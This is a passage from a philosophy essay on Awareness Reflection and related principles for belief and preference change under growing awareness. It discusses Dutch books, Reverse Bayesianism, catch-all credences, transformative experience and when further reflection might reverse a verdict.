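Dividing both sides by P(P⁺ⱼ) gives the conditional form. Weisberg objects to linking Reflection to conditionalisation because people don't know their own minds well enough, and his objection would apply here too.

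### How a bookmaker can exploit a mismatch

Steele and Stefánsson also adapt van Fraassen's Dutch book strategy. Let A be the proposition that it will be sunny. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.5 chance that she will come to have the credences P⁺, which assign 0.3 to A. Her present credence in A, conditional on her coming to have P⁺, is 0.5. This violates the conditional form of Reflection, which requires 0.3.

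A bookmaker starts by selling her three bets:

- Bet 1 pays 1 if A and P⁺ are both true. Her credence in this is 0.5 × 0.5, so she pays 0.25.
- Bet 2 pays 0.5 if P⁺ is false. This has a 0.5 chance, so she pays 0.25.
- Bet 3 pays 0.2 if P⁺ is true. She pays 0.10.

If she does come to have the credences P⁺, the bookmaker buys Bet 4 from her for 0.30. Under this bet, she must pay him 1 if A is true. Her credence in A is now 0.3, so this price also looks fair to her.

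| | P⁺ false | P⁺ true, A true | P⁺ true, A false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of Bets 1 to 3 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Bet 1 pays | 0 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Bet 2 pays | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 3 pays | 0 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Price she gets for Bet 4 | no bet | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| She pays out on Bet 4 | no bet | −1.00 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−0.10** | **−0.10** | **−0.10** |

Bets 1 and 2 together amount to buying a bet on A for 0.50, with a refund if P⁺ is false. If P⁺ is true, she sells the bet on A back for 0.30 and loses 0.20. Bet 3 spreads that loss, so she loses 0.10 whether or not P⁺ is true. If she had erred in the other direction, the bookmaker could have reversed every bet.

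A sure loss doesn't always show that someone is irrational. A bookmaker could use the same strategy against a person who is about to take a drug and sensibly distrusts what she will believe afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson exclude such cases by making the absence of interference part of the proposition P⁺, much as Briggs's qualification restricts the original principle. The bets show that the agent's present credences conflict with the ones she predicts, but the reason to revise the present ones is still that her later, more aware self will be the better judge.

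### Betting on what you cannot name

A betting argument about discoveries that the agent cannot describe may seem odd. In the usual Dutch book arguments, she can list everything she might learn. Pettigrew notes that she can't do this for new possibilities, because she would already be aware of any particular one she considered. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she only has to predict how her old credences may change, not what will change them.

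This reply seems good, because all four bets concern only whether it will be sunny and what her credences will be. Neither she nor the bookmaker needs to have heard of mist, and many different discoveries could lead her to the same credence of 0.3. She needs some basis for her predictions, such as a record of how her credences changed when she thought of new possibilities in the past. Without one, her predictions may be undefined, and then the bookmaker has no prices on which to base the bets.

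Her predictions also don't commit her to any later credence. *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* considers an agent who re-analyses her situation after becoming aware of circumstances she hadn't considered, and arrives at a probability she hadn't planned on. The paper notes that coherence is a condition on current beliefs, including current beliefs about future ones. The woman who expected to assign 0.4 to sunny and ends up at 0.1 is therefore not necessarily incoherent, though she may be surprised.

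### Whether both bets concern the same thing

Steele and Stefánsson's own model suggests a second difficulty with the Dutch book, which they don't discuss. The agent buys a bet on A before her awareness grows and sells one afterwards, and her loss is certain only if both bets pay out in the same circumstances. But in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson hold that awareness growth replaces the old space of possibilities with an entirely new one. As Elmitt (2023) notes in *Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson. Beyond Uncertainty*, a review of their book, this changes the set of possibilities associated with every basic proposition.

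Suppose that before she thinks of mist, the agent would describe a bright but misty morning as sunny, and that afterwards she treats mist as a separate kind of weather that excludes sunshine. If P⁺ is true and the morning is bright and misty, Bet 1 pays her 1 because the weather is sunny in the old sense. She owes nothing on Bet 4 because it isn't sunny in the new sense. She ends up 0.90 ahead. Her credences of 0.5 and 0.3 don't conflict here either, since they are credences in different propositions.

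Steele and Stefánsson would have to answer, as they did to defenders of Reverse Bayesianism, that A is the same proposition throughout. However, calling it the same proposition doesn't guarantee that the two bets pay out under the same conditions. They would if she and the bookmaker agreed on a test that doesn't depend on her categories, such as whether the beach's weather station records at least five hours of sunshine. Thinking of mist might then change her credence in A, but it wouldn't change what would make A true, so the Dutch book would work as before.

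Awareness Reflection is therefore most convincing for propositions whose truth conditions stay the same as awareness grows. Where a new idea changes what an old one covers, the argument from trust also weakens, because there is no single claim that the later self is better placed to judge. The catch-all, "some weather I haven't thought of", must also keep a fixed meaning. If it refers to whatever the agent hasn't thought of at the time, it stops covering mist as soon as she thinks of mist. It has to mean something like "neither sunny nor clouded" both before and after she does.

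Discussing Reverse Bayesianism in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) divides awareness growth into the two stages named in the title. He argues that we need a theory of awareness revision before we can state a rule for belief extension. The same order makes sense for Reflection, since an agent can't compare her credence in A with her expected later credence until she knows which later proposition counts as A.

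### Why Reverse Bayesianism asks for more

The abstract of a talk by Stefánsson, published by Stockholm University, calls the constraints on anticipated awareness growth "surprisingly strict". They are strict in that an agent's predictions determine her present credence, but Awareness Reflection does not limit what she may predict.

In the beach example, suppose you expect to end up in one of two states, each with probability 0.5. In one, you will give 0.6 to sunny and 0.2 to clouded; in the other, these two values are swapped. The catch-all gets 0.2 either way. Your expected later credence is 0.4 in sunny and 0.4 in clouded, so if those are your present credences, you satisfy Awareness Reflection. But you are certain that the ratio between them, now 1:1, will become either 3:1 or 1:3, which violates Reverse Bayesianism.

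If you have a catch-all and plan to follow Reverse Bayesianism, you automatically satisfy Awareness Reflection. With a catch-all, the growth you anticipate is a refinement, and Reverse Bayesianism then requires all your old credences to stay the same, so your expected later credences equal your present ones. The catch-all is necessary for this result, since the woman with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 had none and violated Reflection even though she planned to follow Reverse Bayesianism.

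Awareness Reflection is in turn stronger than Pettigrew's Weak Reflection Principle, which allows the average to use any weights. With the same two future states, credences of 0.5 in sunny and 0.3 in clouded would satisfy Pettigrew's principle, because you get them by weighting the first state at 3/4 and the second at 1/4. But you think the two states are equally likely, so Awareness Reflection allows only 0.4 in each.

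Someone who expects to keep a credence of 0.4 and someone who expects to move to 0.6 or 0.2 will often act alike, because their expected credences are the same. Steele and Stefánsson point out that they may act differently if they dislike uncertainty about their own future beliefs. The second person might avoid the beach because she doesn't want to arrive and find herself three times as confident of cloud as of sun.

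Steele and Stefánsson think this casts further doubt on Reverse Bayesianism. Their Dutch book indeed cannot be used to defend the rule, because a bookmaker cannot guarantee a loss for someone who expects her ratios to change but whose credences balance on average. But the rule could be correct even though an argument for a weaker principle doesn't establish it, and Karni and Vierø have a separate argument from preferences. The beach example doesn't refute the rule either. It stipulates two future states without saying what new idea would make you three times as confident of sun as of cloud, and a defender could reply that no mere idea should have that effect.

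Answering the defender requires a case in which a new idea reasonably changes the ratio even though the agent expected some new idea. Mahtani's coin is no longer such a case, because someone who suspects that there are other designs for the tails side can give 0.5 to heads, 0.45 to the lion and 0.05 to "some other design". Thinking of Stonehenge then gives her no reason to change these credences. The foreign-language cinema is a better case. A filmgoer might expect to think of some new distinction, like the one between easy and difficult language, without knowing whether it will favour thrillers or comedies. She could then satisfy Awareness Reflection while correctly predicting that the ratio will change.

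## When does the principle give no answer, and does it extend to preferences?

Suppose the tenant has never rented a flat before. She suspects that she is overlooking something, but she has no past surprises to go by, and she can't say whether thinking harder would make her more or less confident about her budget. She therefore has no expected later credence to which she could apply Awareness Reflection.

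Steele and Stefánsson allow for such people with a weaker version of the principle. For every proposition A and every set of later credences P⁺, it requires that

P(A | P⁺) ≯ P⁺(A)

In words, her credence in A, supposing that she will come to have the credences P⁺, must not be greater than the credence that P⁺ assigns to A. If she gives zero credence to having P⁺ later, or has no credence about it, the left-hand side is undefined and so isn't greater than anything, which means she complies. The formula also rules out conditional credences that are too low, because it applies to "not A" as well as to A, and if her credence in A is too low, her credence in "not A" is too high. The weaker version is therefore as strict as the original whenever the conditional credence exists, and requires nothing when it doesn't, as with the first-time tenant.

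### A range instead of an average

In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) framed a weaker principle, General Reflection, to cover people with vague opinions. Applying it takes only a range of opinions the person might later hold, and their present opinion must lie within that range.

Van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on Dutch books, so he argued from what a weather forecaster's job requires. Suppose the forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain in the evening, although by his own procedures any data that might arrive overnight would bring the morning forecast below 20%. The evening forecast is supposed to be the best available estimate of the morning one, and he can already see that it is too high.

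General Reflection can constrain someone who has no expected later credence. If the tenant knows only that more thought will leave her with a credence between 0.4 and 0.6 about her budget, she can't calculate an average, but a present credence of 0.65 is still too high. The less she knows about her later opinion, the wider the permitted range becomes. If she might end up anywhere from certain of success to certain of failure, General Reflection permits any credence at all. Expecting a vague later opinion also widens the range. If she expects to judge only that success is at least one-ninth as likely as failure, her present credence can be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.

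For someone with precise credences about her later credences, General Reflection is much stricter, because van Fraassen applies it to the value of bets too. One such bet is on sunny weather and is void unless she comes to give sunny weather a credence of exactly 0.3. If the bet stands, she gains 0.7 if the weather is sunny and loses 0.3 otherwise. Provided she will know her own credences, the bet will be worth nothing to her later, since it will either be void or have an expected value of 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. The range of later values contains only zero, so the bet must be worth zero to her now. It is worth zero now only if her credence in sunny weather, supposing that she will come to give it 0.3, is 0.3, which is what the original Reflection principle requires. The first-time tenant can't work out what such a bet is worth to her now, so she is left with the range.

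### Where a catch-all's probability could come from

Many philosophers doubt that anyone can have a principled credence in a catch-all, since nobody can say what it covers. De Canson replies that you can know a good deal about a proposition without knowing what it covers. For example, someone given a wrapped book might be able to think of only two kinds, novels and poetry, but still have good reason to expect something else if they know the giver loves experimental literature. Conversely, a layperson who hears that physicists are considering two theories may have no idea which is more likely, although neither is a catch-all.

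Economists have modelled such credences in two ways. One is Karni and Vierø's, whose *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017) extends their earlier work to an agent who expects to discover a new consequence. As before, they derive her attitudes from her preferences, so their method can reveal how likely she thinks a discovery is, but not how likely she should think it is.

Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, models beliefs about meeting new objects instead of new consequences. The agent can't name objects she hasn't met, but she can label them by when they first turn up, and so can consider possibilities such as "the third object will be the same as the first". If the chance of a new object depends only on the number of draws and the number of different objects so far, and the chance of a known object depends only on the number of draws and how often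 it has turned up, her credences must follow a rule with two parameters, α and θ. After T draws that produced K different objects,

P(next object is new) = (αK + θ) / (T + θ)

P(next object is known object j) = (nⱼ − α) / (T + θ)

where nⱼ is the number of times that object j has turned up. A higher θ makes new objects more likely at the outset, and a higher α makes past discoveries count for more.

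Suppose a festivalgoer has seen ten films in four genres, and that α is 0.5 and θ is 1. Her credence that the next film will belong to a new genre is (2 + 1)/11, or about 0.27. For a genre she has already seen four times, it is 3.5/11, or about 0.32. Meeting a new genre does not change the ratios between her credences in the known ones, as Reverse Bayesianism requires. Her credence in the genre she has seen four times will rise to 0.375 if it comes up next and otherwise fall to about 0.29. The weighted average of these is about 0.32, her current credence, so Reflection holds too.

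Such an agent therefore has the expectations that the first-time tenant lacks. However, she learns of each new genre by encountering an actual film, so she gains evidence along with awareness. The rule also assumes that every draw comes from a similar process, which is plausible for films at a festival but not for a policymaker considering the first attempt to cool the planet. Schipper mentions forecasting catastrophic inventions as a possible use of the rule, but notes that humanity has only a short record of its own creativity.

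Steele and Stefánsson give no catch-all to people who don't suspect that they are missing any possibilities, since it would play no part in their reasoning. De Canson argues that these people must have one, because orthodox Bayesianism requires anyone who considers a proposition to consider its negation as well. Someone who considers "the book is a novel or poetry" therefore also considers "the book is neither". Discovering short stories divides that second proposition, so all awareness growth becomes refinement. De Canson's argument shows that an orthodox model must contain a catch-all, but it doesn't settle what credence an unsuspecting person has in it. A positive credence would attribute to her a doubt that she doesn't have. A credence of zero would represent her as certain that the book is a novel or poetry, and conditionalisation could never raise that credence when she thought of short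 stories.

### Growth or transformation?

Even an agent with definite expectations about her future credences need not follow them if she expects epistemic interference, most clearly from drugs. Steele and Stefánsson also imagine an arts festival that changes your outlook so deeply that your beliefs afterwards differ fundamentally from your present ones, neither for the better nor for the worse. They think you may then have no reason to match your credences to those you expect to have.

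A drug acts separately from any new ideas you have, but at the festival the new ideas could themselves cause the transformation. This makes it hard to tell beforehand whether you expect to be transformed or merely more aware. Steele and Stefánsson hold that no general rule identifies the rational response to a new possibility, and that even a large change may be reasonable, so the size of the expected change won't settle the question. They tentatively suggest asking instead whether anything interferes with the process of deliberation, but they don't say what counts as interference, apart from mentioning drugs and "strongly disruptive experiences".

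Van Fraassen's defence of Reflection doesn't fill this gap. He imagines a scientist whose team has discovered that a dietary deficiency makes people believe in materialism, and who knows he will have this deficiency for the next five years. If the scientist can still control his new sympathies, he should resolve to change his mind only for good reasons, and can then trust his later opinion. If he can't, his statements will no longer express considered opinions, and Reflection doesn't apply. The transformed festivalgoer fits neither description, since she controls her thinking and has real opinions but judges things differently. If she may set aside any change in her credences by calling it a transformation, Awareness Reflection will rarely require anything of her.

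Steele and Stefánsson themselves wonder whether an agent would ever both have credences about her later credences and be certain that nothing will interfere. They also accept that the norm might only describe how a rational person arrives at her credences, by working out what a better-placed version of herself might think and taking the average. It may also be just one case of a general duty to defer to experts, as Brian Hedden has argued for reflection principles. They still consider it a substantive norm, and find it surprising that expecting new ideas should work so much like expecting new evidence.

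### Paying to bind yourself

The argument for trusting a more aware self applies to preferences as well as beliefs. Under Steele and Stefánsson's Preference Awareness Reflection, if the only change you expect between now and some later time is a gain in awareness, you shouldn't predict that you will rank two actions differently then than you do now.

"Predict" has a technical meaning here, because the principle concerns the expected utility you expect to assign later. Suppose going to the beach is now 1 unit of utility better for you than staying at home. You think there is an 80% chance that, once you have thought of the missing kind of weather, home will be better by 1, and a 20% chance that the beach will be better by 9. The expected later advantage of the beach is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 9 = 1, the same as now. You therefore satisfy the principle even though you think you will probably come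 to prefer staying at home.

If you satisfy Awareness Reflection and expect your preferences between risk-free outcomes to stay the same, you automatically satisfy this principle. But a new idea might reasonably change those preferences too, so Steele and Stefánsson look for a direct argument. They say the usual Dutch book doesn't work here, and argue instead from what you would pay to limit your own choices. If you prefer the beach now but predict that you will prefer to stay at home, you should be willing to pay now to remove the option of staying at home, and it seems irrational to pay for fewer options.

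Steele and Stefánsson raise an objection to this. A father who vividly remembers the sleepless nights with his toddlers might pay for a vasectomy so that he can't later give in to the temptation to have another child. He may be rational, even though he is paying to limit his options. They reply that he knows more about life with small children now than he will once the memory has faded, whereas the beachgoer would be paying to stop herself from acting on greater awareness.

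This reply distinguishes the two cases, but it also shows that willingness to pay isn't what makes the beachgoer irrational, since both of them pay and only she overrules someone better placed to judge. The argument therefore depends on the same trust in a more aware self as Awareness Reflection, so it doesn't independently support that principle.

### Choosing to become a parent

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some of life's biggest decisions can't be made rationally. For example, you can't know what having a child would be like for you until you have one, so you can't assign a value to the experience beforehand.

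Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree that the change may be radical, but treat it as awareness growth that you can anticipate. A new parent might discover a kind of tiredness that still lets one function reasonably well, or realize that the child's sociability affects how much the parent enjoys other people's company. Before becoming a parent, you can represent such things with a catch-all and ask how a more aware version of yourself would value it. If v stands for your present values and v⁺ for values you might have later, then for each action f and event E, including the catch-all,

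v(f(E) | v⁺) = v⁺(f(E))

where f(E) is the outcome of doing f if E is true, and v⁺ on the left again stands for the proposition that you will have those values without any interference.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 0.6 chance that, as a parent, she would value the part of parenthood she can't yet imagine at 10, and a 0.4 chance that she would value it at −5. She should value it now at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4. This averaging assumes that she is sure that only her awareness will grow, that she expects her credences in the events to stay the same, and that she doesn't mind which values she ends up with. If her credences may change too, she must average the products of probability and value.

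Paul would ask where the 0.6 and 0.4 come from. Steele and Stefánsson suggest observing people like yourself who have had the experience, and remembering how the unexpected turned out in similar decisions. In career changes, for instance, surprises may be moderately good or moderately bad. Steele and Stefánsson prefer this to basing the decision on how much you like discovery in general, which would reduce everything unknown about parenthood to the pleasure or discomfort of being surprised. Basing it on your liking for discovery is close to Paul's suggestion and to how they read Karni and Vierø's catch-all.

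They also suggest that someone who fears parenthood will change her fundamental values can set aside the futures in which she becomes a different person whom she has no reason to trust, and average over the rest. She then doesn't need to be certain that nothing will interfere. But if she thinks the remaining futures have only a 1% chance, her present values will depend entirely on them.

Steele and Stefánsson's answer to Paul is convincing when a decision resembles earlier ones made by the agent or by people like her. If there are no such earlier decisions, she is in the same position as the first-time tenant, and Steele and Stefánsson concede that the principle may rarely apply.

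### What clarifying your values is worth

London and Mohseni (2025) use a similar principle in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. In their opening example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. If they divide it, one person's gain seems to be the other's loss, until they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. "Divide the orange" covers several actions, one of which gives each person the part they want.

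Their Refinement Reflection Principle says that the utility you now assign to an action A must equal the utility you expect to assign to it after thinking it through. If you will divide A into two versions with utilities u₁ and u₂, and q is the probability that doing A would mean doing the first, then

U(A) = E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂]

where E stands for the expected value, given your present uncertainty about what you will discover. London and Mohseni prove that dividing an action in this way has positive expected value under four conditions. The principle must hold, the action must be one of the best you can now see, both versions must have a positive probability, and you must think it possible that they differ in utility. They assume at this stage that thinking costs nothing. The quantity you maximise is the utility of the best available action. (An earlier passage multiplies utility by the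 probability of the action, but the theorem doesn't.)

The proof relies on the fact that the better of two unequal versions is better than their average. If an action worth 5 turns out to have two equally likely versions worth 8 and 2, you can choose the one worth 8. The proof needs the reflection principle because without it you might value the action at 5 while expecting to find versions worth 4 and 2, and refining the action would then seem to make you worse off.

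The gain also depends on the agent being able to choose between the versions. The arborist and the baker can decide who gets the seeds. When the beachgoer thinks of mist, "go to the beach" divides into going in mist and going without it, but she can't choose which she will do.

### Will more thought reverse the verdict?

When thinking does have a cost, London and Mohseni advise continuing until the expected gain falls below that cost. In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, a forum post from August, West (2026) also asks when to stop, but for people comparing actions by their total effects on everyone. Let v be your current estimate of how much better one action is than another. In the spirit of Awareness Reflection, West assumes that a rational person can't predict whether further reflection will raise or lower v.

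Let R be the expected squared distance between v and the estimate you would reach after unlimited reflection. A standard result in probability, Cantelli's inequality, then limits the chance that reflection would reverse your verdict:

P(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R)

In the beach example, v is 1 and R is 0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 8² = 16, so the chance of a reversal is at most 94%. The actual chance was 80%. If v were three times the square root of R, the limit would be 10%.

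West proposes to estimate R from how much your estimate has moved so far, assuming that people tend to think first of the considerations they regard as most important. Similarly, the chess program Stockfish searches longer when its preferred move has recently changed. Pedro Afonso, commenting on the post, objected that chess engines can rely on such methods because their developers trained them on a vast number of similar games. West agreed that estimates of R deserve some scepticism.

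The model best fits people who already have the relevant facts but haven't combined them. West's example is someone who knows that people who give up beef replace some of it with meat from smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms per calorie, but hasn't concluded that a campaign against beef could do harm. The model fits less well when people lack a concept they would need, as the early industrialists did.

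West was responding to Anthony DiGiovanni, who doubts that v is a single number. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, evaluates actions with an imprecise expected value that allows for unknown possibilities, and argues that this leaves us unable to compare them. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, adds that choosing one precise value would be arbitrary, because we can describe the possible consequences only coarsely. We also can't assume that unknown benefits and harms cancel out. If the reasonable values of v run from −2 to 3, it isn't clear which action is better, so there is no verdict whose reversal West's formula could measure.

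DiGiovanni also considers the objection that refusing to compare actions violates plausible principles of deference, and replies that those principles don't show which action has better expected consequences, or why. This seems right about Reflection, which relates one estimate to another but can't supply an estimate to start from. West's inequality holds for anyone who has values for v and R, but a person's past revisions are a much better guide to those values when she is choosing between two research projects than when she is weighing effects on the whole future.
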